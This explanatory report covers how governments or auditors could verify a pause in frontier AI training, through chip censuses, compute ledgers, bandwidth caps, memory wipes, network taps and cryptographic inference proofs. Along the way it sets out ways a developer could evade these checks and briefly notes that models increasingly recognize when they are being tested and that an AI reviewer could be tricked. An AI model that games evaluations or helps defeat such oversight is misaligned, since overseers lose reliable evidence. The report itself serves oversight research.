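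According to Scher, a ban is easier to verify when testing an idea takes many chips and few people have the skills to do the work. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Criminal penalties would also help by deterring people and investors. He guesses informally that such penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

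Automation may undo part of this if AI systems do most of the research, because there would be fewer human researchers to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, and a developer can copy an AI system at will. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, and counts five of them as useful without being verification in the usual sense.

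| Group | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Small projects leave few physical traces |
| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, signed statements by several employees | Inspectors see only what is on the organization's systems |
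| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, screening what models write | The checks do not cover undeclared chips, and most need more development |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Securing algorithms, limiting models that can do AI research | This slows violators but does not detect them |

Scher judges that governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed employee statements without much difficulty, though the statements would not stop a competent cheat. The mechanisms for checking chip use are the furthest from ready. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these need more work before inspectors could rely on them. AI code review is already sold for finding bugs, but to use it here, inspectors would have to be sure that it ran every time it should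 have and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. Capping what a model can do is not yet feasible, because no test can establish the upper limit of its abilities.

Scher considers secret data centers the biggest difficulty and remains unsure how easy verification would be overall. A voluntary pause by a known company is a simpler case because its staff, offices and most of its chips are in known places. The second group of mechanisms suits this case best, but the most useful mechanism for small experiments is in the third group. Inspectors would review the code of a large training run for methods that were not known before the ban. Scher intends this to stop secret projects from using monitored clusters to scale up their discoveries. After a pause, inspectors could use the same check to see whether a company had used the time to improve its methods.

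### Three cases and four dividing lines

A workable rule would let a developer repair a dangerous fault but not make its models more capable. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which took 69 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization, and wants to do three things during a six-week pause. The first is the fine-tuning repair from the earlier example, which takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second is RL on coding tasks with 20,000 chips for all six weeks, which takes 20 million GPU-hours and, at 14% utilization, about 10²⁵ FLOP. The third is a thousand scaling experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. The limits in the table are illustrative.

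| Dividing line | Safety repair | RL on coding tasks | A thousand experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10²⁴ further FLOP for any model and its descendants | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, as each starts a new model |
| Further training at most 15% of the original run | Allowed | Allowed at 10% if measured in FLOP, forbidden at 29% if measured in GPU-hours | No original run to compare with |
| Only work with a safety purpose | Allowed | Forbidden, if the developer labels it honestly | Forbidden, if the developer labels them honestly |
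| No measurable gain in capability | Allowed, if scores do not rise | Forbidden, but only a later test shows it | Allowed, as no capable model results |

The cumulative limit separates the repair from the RL run by a wide margin, so an evaluator could tolerate quite large errors in the FLOP estimates. However, a developer could keep every copy under the limit by making twenty copies of the model, giving each a twentieth of the RL and then averaging their weights into one model. The count for the merged model must therefore include the training of all the copies.

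A limit set as a ratio to the original run is less reliable. As the table shows, whether the RL run is within the limit can depend on the unit, which is a good reason to count GPU-hours. A ratio also gives the largest allowance to the largest model, so a developer with a 10²⁷-FLOP model could do ten times as much further training as one with a 10²⁶-FLOP model. This works against the pause if its purpose is to hold back the most capable systems.

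Purpose gives the right answer in all three cases, provided that the developer is honest. Anthropic has published one attempt to measure it. About 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally. Such a rule at least removes the benefit of calling mixed work safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded evaluators will monitor metrics of this kind. But someone still has to decide how much each job serves each purpose. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its RL tasks and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and those improvements could easily make the next model more capable as well.

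Testing for capability gain is easier than measuring capability outright, because an evaluator can run the same tests on the checkpoints from before and after the change. A jump in coding scores would expose an RL run that the developer had described as a repair. Scher cautions that current tests cannot be conclusive, since models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. He would treat a jump as grounds for investigation. Combining this test with a GPU-hour limit on each model would handle both the repair and the RL run fairly well.

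Neither would catch the experiments. A cap on total GPU-hours for all training could limit them, but only if it were extremely low. The specimen clause's allowance of 5 million GPU-hours would permit about 7,000 experiments of this size. Limiting the developer to a hundred would require a cap of about 70,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 70 chips running for six weeks. That is about one in 8,000 chips in a fleet of 550,000, so a small error in the accounts could easily hide it.

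Reviewing the next large run for new methods is more promising. Before the pause, the developer would give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of its training code. The evaluator could later compare that code with the code of the next run and ask when and how the developer arrived at each change. A new type of network layer would be easy to notice, but scaling experiments often produce less visible changes, such as a better learning rate (the number that controls how far each update moves the weights). The developer could claim that its engineers had guessed the better rate.

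## Counting chips and accounting for their use

The specimen clause allows a developer 5 million GPU-hours for smaller training jobs, but an evaluator can't enforce that limit without knowing how many GPU-hours the developer had in total. The evaluator can work this out from a census of the chips the developer owns or rents and the compute ledger, which records how their hours were used. If the census is complete and the ledger accounts for nearly all the hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

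Much of the work on counting chips and accounting for their use goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and check that other countries followed theirs. In his design, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, developers keep enough records of each run to explain the snapshots, and governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. He also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, credit him with early versions of the chip registry and the record of what each chip did.

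### Where the count comes from

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. From there the chips pass through packaging firms and server makers to a developer or a cloud company, and each firm keeps invoices and shipping records. Scher and Thiergart would turn these records into a chain of custody, in which every firm documents each transfer. To estimate one developer's fleet, an inspector would add up the chips it has bought and rented, then subtract those it has resold, retired or rented out.

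New chips are easier to count than old ones. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. Sales records identify the buyer, who may not be the user. If a cloud company bought 50,000 chips, only its own records show which customer is using them. Chips held by an undisclosed partner might not appear in the developer's census.

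An inspector can test the census by picking serial numbers from it at random and asking to see the chips. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this test can't reveal chips that the developer left off the list. To find those, the inspector has to pick serial numbers from the sellers' records or from the racks and look them up in the census.

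At 40% utilization, 6,900 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks. If a developer with a million chips has not declared that many of them, a sample of about 430 chips from the sellers' records has a 95% chance of including an undeclared one. Checking so few chips is easier than getting sales records that include purchases through intermediaries.

### Checking where the chips are

A count is valid only for the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras aimed at the racks and joint monitoring of every entrance through which hardware could pass, as some nuclear weapons treaties allow. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a server or moved a chip.

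Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by measuring signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

**distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, though usually not to a single building.

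The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that current chips aren't built to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart were unsure how well Nvidia had protected it. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of how long it would take to prepare each method if governments were strongly committed to it.

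| Method | What inspectors learn | Main gap | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners and locations | Who holds which chips, and where | It relies on honest reports | Under 1 year |
| Physical count with serial numbers | Whether the listed chips are present | It misses sites that nobody has listed | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of fences and entrances | Whether chips leave between visits | It gives no information on use | Under 2 years |
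| Signal delay | The region a chip is in | An attacker may extract the key | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Whether anyone has interfered with a chip | It reveals tampering but does not prevent it | 1 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart designed these methods to detect cheating by governments that might spend billions of dollars on it. MIRI notes that some would be excessive for regulating domestic companies, which are usually less willing to break the law. For a six-week pause at a known company, invoices, rental contracts and a few hundred serial numbers may be enough.

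### Excluding hardware that cannot support a large run

Inspectors only need to account for chips at sites with enough AI chips for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart first separate AI chips from other chips using the American export-control rules, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centers. This removes most ordinary processors and gaming chips. Inspectors then exclude sites with too few AI chips for a large training run, after confirming the numbers in person. The remaining sites have to show what their chips are doing, or that they are switched off.

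The size below which a site can be left out of the count depends on the rule and on the length of the pause. Even running at their 16-bit peak for all six weeks, 2,700 H100s would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP, so a site of that size could not train one of the specimen clause's Large Models from scratch on its own. But it could easily fine-tune an existing one. The safety repair in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would take 100 chips about eight hours at 40% utilization. A count that leaves out small sites can therefore help rule out new large training runs, but not changes to existing models.

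Several small sites can also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and think a government would accept a 30% higher cost to hide a run by splitting it like this. The rules therefore need to limit the total number of excluded chips as well as the number at each site. If a developer with a million chips has ten excluded sites of 2,700 chips each, inspectors leave 2.7% of its chips unchecked.

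In a long agreement, the size limit would also have to fall as training methods become more efficient.

### The compute ledger

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can set the available hours against the reported ones:

**chips owned or rented × hours = declared uses + idle time + unexplained remainder**

A million H100-equivalents supply about 1.0 billion GPU-hours over 42 days. Suppose the developer can document 880 million hours of customer service and permitted research and another 70 million of idle time. That leaves about 58 million hours, or 5.8%, unexplained. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The developer would argue that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

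A small unexplained remainder does not show that training has stopped, because the developer can hide forbidden work in the other terms of the equation. It might label a training job as customer service, or report busy chips as idle. If it leaves chips out of the census, their hours are missing from both sides and the equation still balances. The total error is the unexplained remainder plus any hours that were mislabeled, falsely reported as idle, or left uncounted.

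A developer can also list a real job in the ledger but overstate its GPU-hours. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may make the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer could claim to have repeated the calculations without doing so, and use the third of the reported chip time that this frees for something else.

Current chips give an auditor little independent evidence of how they have been used. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in tamper-resistant log, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The natural source for a ledger of chip use is the developer's own scheduling software, so outsiders need to check the ledger against other evidence, such as electricity use or a cloud company's bills.

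Views differ on whether this is practical now. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, argues in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the technical tools are not ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. He has in mind countries with a reason to cheat. Auditors could start on a ledger with existing technology if the company opened its records to them, but they could not yet be confident of defeating a determined attempt to falsify it.

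### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed proposal for such a ledger came from the AI Futures Project in November 2026. Under its "verified compute allocation disclosures", a company would regularly publish how it divided its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every kind of slowdown short of switching off the chips needs something like this. Even a rule against using a new model to help build its successor does little if the company can run the model on unmonitored chips. He has medium confidence in these arguments.

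*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with the company logging every workload, meaning any job that runs on its chips. Each record includes the chip type, the GPU-hours, the time window, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who is responsible | What else the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner | Code, datasets, links to the jobs and AI agents that it started, and a link to any agent that started it |
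| Inference for customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | An internal access key | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the output feeds into training, links to any research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | A named owner | Model, amount of text, transcript, links to the workloads that it monitors |

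In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one research record shows that a user called mchen used 96,000 GPU-hours to run train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9. An auditor could open the program to see what it does. The inference records contain no transcript if the work falls under a zero-data-retention arrangement, in which the company keeps no copy of the conversation. An auditor then has to rely on the account, the model and the amount of text.

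An auditor can check whether the amount of text in an inference record is consistent with the GPU time listed for it. Three of the illustrative records show 41 million tokens (word fragments) in 310 GPU-hours, 6.2 million in 45 and 52,000 in 0.4, which is roughly 130,000 tokens per GPU-hour in each case. If another record listed 310 GPU-hours for only 10 million tokens, the auditor could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Real rates vary much more, because models differ in size and servers are busier at some hours than others, so an unusual rate would be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

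**Weighting the chips.** Dean and Larsen would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Each GPU in an Nvidia GB200 system has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so mchen's 96,000 hours would count as 240,000. If the company used a ratio of 2.0 instead, they would count as 192,000, and the research total would omit a fifth of the job. A company could understate its capabilities work by running it on whichever chips the conversion undervalues.

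No single ratio is right for every job, since generating text depends heavily on memory speed while pretraining depends more on arithmetic. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios so that outsiders can question them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws based on compute, and recommend standards that every company would apply in the same way.

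AI systems and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and any internal inference that supports these. They admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are unclear. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't greatly improve its models through work classified as non-capabilities.

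Chips that are switched off or unused go into a separate idle category, which includes spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give two examples of a possible final allocation, one for a company working normally and one for a company that has deliberately slowed its research.

| Use | Working normally | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
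| Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the allocation, the method behind it, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, 30 picks would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though readers would still have to recognize it from the company's description.

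The public would not see individual records, but the auditor would have to work from them to confirm the totals, and so would need access to code, datasets and conversations that the company would never publish. Dean and Larsen expect that real liability for false statements in the disclosure would also lead executives and directors to check the figures more carefully. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that staff might deceive their leadership.

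### The claim that error could be held to 6%

Dean and Larsen call this procedure their baseline, and they don't think it is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a real limit would have a strong reason to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack, five of which target the logging stage. The other two are using computing power outside the company and classifying capabilities work as something else, and both are among the attacks that worry them most. A company could do either without explicitly lying, so Dean and Larsen would require it to state in each disclosure that it does neither.

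They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to deceive the auditor. According to Lifland, any such audit must confirm that the compute the auditor can see went to the uses the company claimed, and that the company is not using other compute the auditor can't see.

Dean and Larsen estimated the 6% by reasoning about attacks and ways to counter them, not by measuring an error rate. No auditor appears to have tested the procedure at an AI company. In the blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent and that they are "not very confident in any given detail". The nearest public precedent is Anthropic's breakdown of its research compute for a week in July, which the company compiled itself.

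A company could test the claimed 6% error by hiding a known number of GPU-hours in its own fleet and seeing how many the auditors find. Until someone does this, 6% is best treated as a target. It is also large relative to some of the limits auditors would check. Larsen and Dean, for example, discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

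### How large a run could fit inside the error

The largest run that the error could hide follows from four quantities:

**hidden FLOP = chips × seconds × error × useful FLOP per second per chip**

A developer with a million H100-equivalents has about 1.0 billion GPU-hours over a 42-day pause, and with an error of 6% it could hide 60 million of them. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the hidden hours allow about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Those hours are also twelve times the specimen clause's allowance for smaller training jobs, and enough for about 86,000 of the small experiments described earlier.

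Google's PaLM, the largest model for which Shavit gave a figure in 2023, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model (2024). The hidden run could therefore be about four times the size of GPT-4's and more than twice that of Llama 3.1. It would also produce a much better model than GPT-4, because developers now get more out of each operation. But it would be less than a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

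Changing any of the assumptions changes the result in proportion.

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Error | Length of pause | Hidden GPU-hours | Hidden FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6% | 42 days | 60 million | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 6% | 42 days | 6 million | 8.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 million | 6% | 42 days | 302 million | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 million | 1% | 42 days | 10 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 million | 20% | 42 days | 202 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
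| 1 million | 6% | 14 days | 20 million | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 million | 6% | 365 days | 526 million | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |

The same percentage error in accounting for chip use could hide a much larger training run at a large developer than at a small one. If a developer with a million chips paused training for six weeks, auditors could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the error were below about 7%. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the specimen clause, they would need an error below 0.7%. The draft international agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require an error below 0.07%, which no accounting system for a fleet of this size is likely to achieve.

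The possible size of the hidden run also depends on the assumed speed. If the developer used an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one, the run could be nearly twice as large. If it spent the hours on RL at 14% utilization, the run would total only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that could still improve an existing model considerably.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable therefore depends on what the pause is for. Suppose a developer has delayed a pretraining run that would use half of its million chips. If it secretly trains on 6% of its chips for the whole six-week pause, it does as much work as the full run would have done in five days. A rival worried about falling behind might tolerate that. But a government that wants to be sure nobody trains another model of GPT-4's size could not rely on the ledger alone.

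These figures are upper limits, because hidden hours are useful for pretraining only if they fall on thousands of well-connected chips for days or weeks at a time. The missing 6% is probably poor bookkeeping if it consists of a few minutes on every chip in the fleet, but it could be a training run if it consists of 60,000 neighboring chips. Auditors should therefore ask for the unexplained hours by cluster and by day as well as in total. This breakdown would help less with detecting reinforcement learning, because a developer can generate the model's attempts on scattered chips and adjust the weights on a much smaller cluster.

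## Telling training from inference inside a data center

A developer can make its compute ledger balance by listing a training job as inference for customers. To catch this, an inspector needs evidence from inside the data center showing whether the chips listed under inference were used for it. Training and inference differ in how much data the chips exchange and in what they keep in memory.

In a large pretraining run, groups of chips process different pieces of text to calculate how the weights should change. They pool these changes over a fast network every few seconds so that all copies of the model stay identical. The training software also keeps a history of recent changes to each weight, which it uses to calculate the next ones. The chips hold and update the weights and this history for weeks, while very little data leaves the building. Inference consists of small, independent jobs.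 A group of chips receives a customer's text, sends back a reply and can then delete both.

Training generates far more network traffic than inference. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the researcher Joshua Clymer puts the capacity of the fast links between racks (cabinets of servers) at about 400 GB per second. By his figures, Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 20 KB of incoming text per second for a rack of 100.

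### Classifying workloads from measurements

Ideally, an inspector could recognize training without seeing the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest using sensors outside the chip to measure its power draw, how busy its cores are, and how much data it exchanges within its server and with other servers. Software would then compare the readings with those of known jobs and estimate whether the chip is taking part in a large training run.

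A developer that knows about the sensors can try to make the readings misleading. It could send meaningless data between chips serving customers, so that inference resembles training, or slow its training until the traffic looks ordinary. Most of an RL run is inference, so the developer would not need to disguise that part.

False alarms are also a problem at this scale. A fleet of a million H100-equivalents fills about 10,000 racks of the size Clymer assumes. If the software wrongly flags one rack in a thousand each day, inspectors would have to investigate about 420 false alarms over a six-week pause. For each one, they would probably have to ask for the confidential records that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

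Scher and Thiergart therefore consider classification more promising if inspectors first restrict how chips can communicate. A chip that can't exchange updates fast enough can't contribute much to a large training run, whatever its readings look like.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Under such a restriction, the operator divides the data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips in the same pod can communicate quickly, but their connection to anything outside the pod is slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart think communication limits may be among the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because the limits use existing technology and inspectors need little access.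 MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that the capacity of a cable is a physical limit, so it still holds if an attacker defeats the security software.

Suppose each rack trains a copy of a trillion-weight model and has to send out a 2 TB update (two bytes per weight) after every step.

| Connection between racks | Speed | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|
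| Fast training network | 400 GB per second | 5 seconds |
| Ordinary internet speed | 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours |
| Cap for text only | 100 KB per second | 231 days |

Developers can train with less communication than this by exchanging updates rarely and compressing them. Clymer estimates that exchanging updates rarely reduces traffic at least 1,000-fold and that compression reduces it at least 100-fold. If these savings multiply, the combined reduction of at least 100,000-fold would easily make up for a cap of 100 MB per second, which is 4,000 times slower than the fast network, but would not fully make up for a cap of 100 KB per second, which is 4 million times slower.

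Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more detailed design. Each pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and a device on its outside connection limits traffic to 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second in each direction. A router sends every customer request to a pod chosen at random. Random routing makes it hard to spread one model over several pods, because a pod that has finished its part of a calculation can't pass the result to the pod that needs it next.

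Lucid Computing applies the design to a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for the largest current models. The training state of such a model would take up at least 480 TB, the memory of about 36 pods. The company estimates that training the model under the design would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as on an ordinary cluster. At that rate, a run that normally occupies 440 pods for three months would take the same pods almost 90 years. But an AI system produced the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing says it is preparing a test version.

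Its cap is also 1,250 times higher than the 100 KB per second that Clymer considers enough for text. Lucid Computing wants to leave room for customers who send many images, which could bring 30 to 60 MB per second into a busy pod. But raising the cap tenfold divides the penalty for training by ten. At 125 MB per second, a pod could receive a complete set of new weights for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, in a little over two hours. Random routing would hardly slow this down, since every pod can use the same new weights. The design might therefore deter a developer from pretraining a much larger model, which is all Lucid Computing claims, but do little to stop RL on an existing one.

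Honest developers would have to rebuild part of their service. A pod could only answer requests, so the model's web searches and programs would have to run elsewhere. Each request would have to include the whole conversation so far, because the next pod would not have a copy of it. Loading a six-trillion-weight model through the capped connection would take 13 hours, unless the operator had a separate, monitored channel for approved weights.

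### Erasing memory so that training state cannot survive

A bandwidth cap slows the movement of training state but lets it build up inside a pod. Inspectors could prevent this buildup by making the operator erase all memory at regular intervals and reload only approved models, but they would also need proof that no training state survived.

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how the engineering firm Amodo Design tested one way of getting this proof on Nvidia H200 chips. The inspector sends the machine a short starting number, from which the machine calculates a very long series of values that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for the values at randomly chosen places and accepts only answers that arrive within about a millisecond. Each value depends on many earlier ones, so a machine that had kept other data in that space could not recalculate the missing values in time. In the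 test, recalculating a missing value took at least 65,536 steps, and the server's main processor could do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

All devices must hold their values at the same time, or the developer could move its training state between devices while inspectors erased them one by one. Some memory is always left unerased because it holds the operating system and drivers needed to carry out the erasure. Amodo Design hopes to keep this remainder below about 1 GB, and it has not yet found a way to erase the memory in network switches.

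From its measurements, the firm estimates that erasing the working memory of a GB200 server would take 43 minutes, and that erasing the disks as well would bring the total to more than 24 hours. The longer estimate assumes that 15 TB of storage would fill at the same rate as the 1 TB disk in the test, which took about an hour and 35 minutes.

Wiping working memory is useful if it happens before the developer can finish sending new weights to the machines. Clymer considers a model split into independent parts of 3 GB, each on its own server. Under a cap of 100 KB per second, sending one part takes more than eight hours. Wiping every eight hours would interrupt the transfer and take up about 9% of the chips' time. Under Lucid Computing's cap, the transfer takes 24 seconds, so no practical wiping schedule could interrupt it.

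### Network taps and recomputation of outputs

Inspectors could also record everything that enters and leaves the machines and check whether the declared model produced the outputs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how two rival countries might do this without revealing their secrets to each other.

The process starts with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the originals. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to load the matching originals into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. The facility releases only an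 answer in an agreed format, such as pass or fail. The developer can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspector wants, because the new versions would have different hashes.

A developer could still hide information in traffic that looks normal, for example in the exact timing of messages or in rarely used parts of their headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway device that removes such signals in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their design taps optical fibers with passive splitters, which divert some of the light and contain no processor that either side would have to trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

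The complete system in the working draft is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Guards and cameras would have to protect the taps, and other sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals that bypass them. The sealed facility must also hold a copy of the model's weights. A commenter on Clymer's post called that "a tough ask" between adversaries, and Clymer agreed it was a big downside.

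### Why honest results do not always match

Recomputation is complicated because a model often doesn't give exactly the same output for the same input. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and after the second addition it rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

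A model performs billions of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two possible next words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change the rest of the reply. Inspectors can keep one changed word from affecting the rest of the comparison by checking each token separately. They give the model the recorded reply up to that point and check whether the next recorded token is a plausible choice. Developers can also make their software calculate in a fixed order, though this slows it somewhat.

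According to Clymer, about 1% of honest outputs still failed to match in the prototypes available when he wrote. If an inspector tolerates this much error, a developer could make its own machines unusually consistent and use the whole 1% to hide outputs from a forbidden model. On a rack capped at 100 KB per second, that is up to 1 KB per second. Over six weeks, 10,000 such racks could send out as much as 36 TB, or about 9 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each.

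### Anthropic's provable inference prototype

A cryptographic proof can show which model wrote a reply without anyone rerunning the model or seeing its weights. In early November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that proofs of this kind could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, had already said that current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running.

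The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it then calculates a proof that connects the fingerprint, the customer's request and the reply. Anyone who has the proof and those three items can check it on an ordinary computer, and the check fails if a different model produced the reply.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports measurements of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Creating the fingerprint takes 39 minutes. Per chip, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's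 *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

The overhead would matter less if an inspector asked for proofs of only a random sample of requests. Proving one request in 10,000 would add just under 1% to the chip time. Network taps could record hashes of the requests and replies before the inspector chooses the sample, so that any later changes to them could be detected.

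FlashProve avoids rounding differences by using a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Most services don't run their models this way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared the whole-number model with 192 replies from ordinary inference and found none that matched at every position. Full matches would be rare even if the two versions agreed on most tokens. If 99% of tokens matched, a 500-token reply would match in full less than 1% of the time. Still, a developer would have to either serve customers with the whole-number version or accept a looser check, which gives a weaker guarantee.

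The prototype also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and it works only with models that use part of their network for each token. The fast version of the checking software has no formal guarantee of correctness. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*

The main limitation for verifying a pause is that each proof covers only one reply. It provides no evidence about chips that produced no reply, so an inspector would still need the chip count and a way to match the proved work to the available GPU-hours.

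### Proofs of compartmentalization

Training is hard to recognize, partly because a developer can invent new ways to do it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes checking for a property that inference naturally has and, it argues, frontier training can't have.

A data center's work is compartmentalized if it divides into jobs with small inputs and small outputs, each of which takes only a limited amount of computation. Every job must start from the same fixed copy of the model and its software. If *P* is that fixed copy, and job *i* has input *xᵢ* and output *yᵢ*, then for every job:

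**yᵢ = P(xᵢ), with size of xᵢ ≤ A, size of yᵢ ≤ B and computation ≤ C**

Answering a customer fits this definition because anyone with the fixed model and the customer's text could reproduce the reply without knowing what else the machine had done. The parties would set *A*, *B* and *C* just high enough for the longest requests they want to allow.

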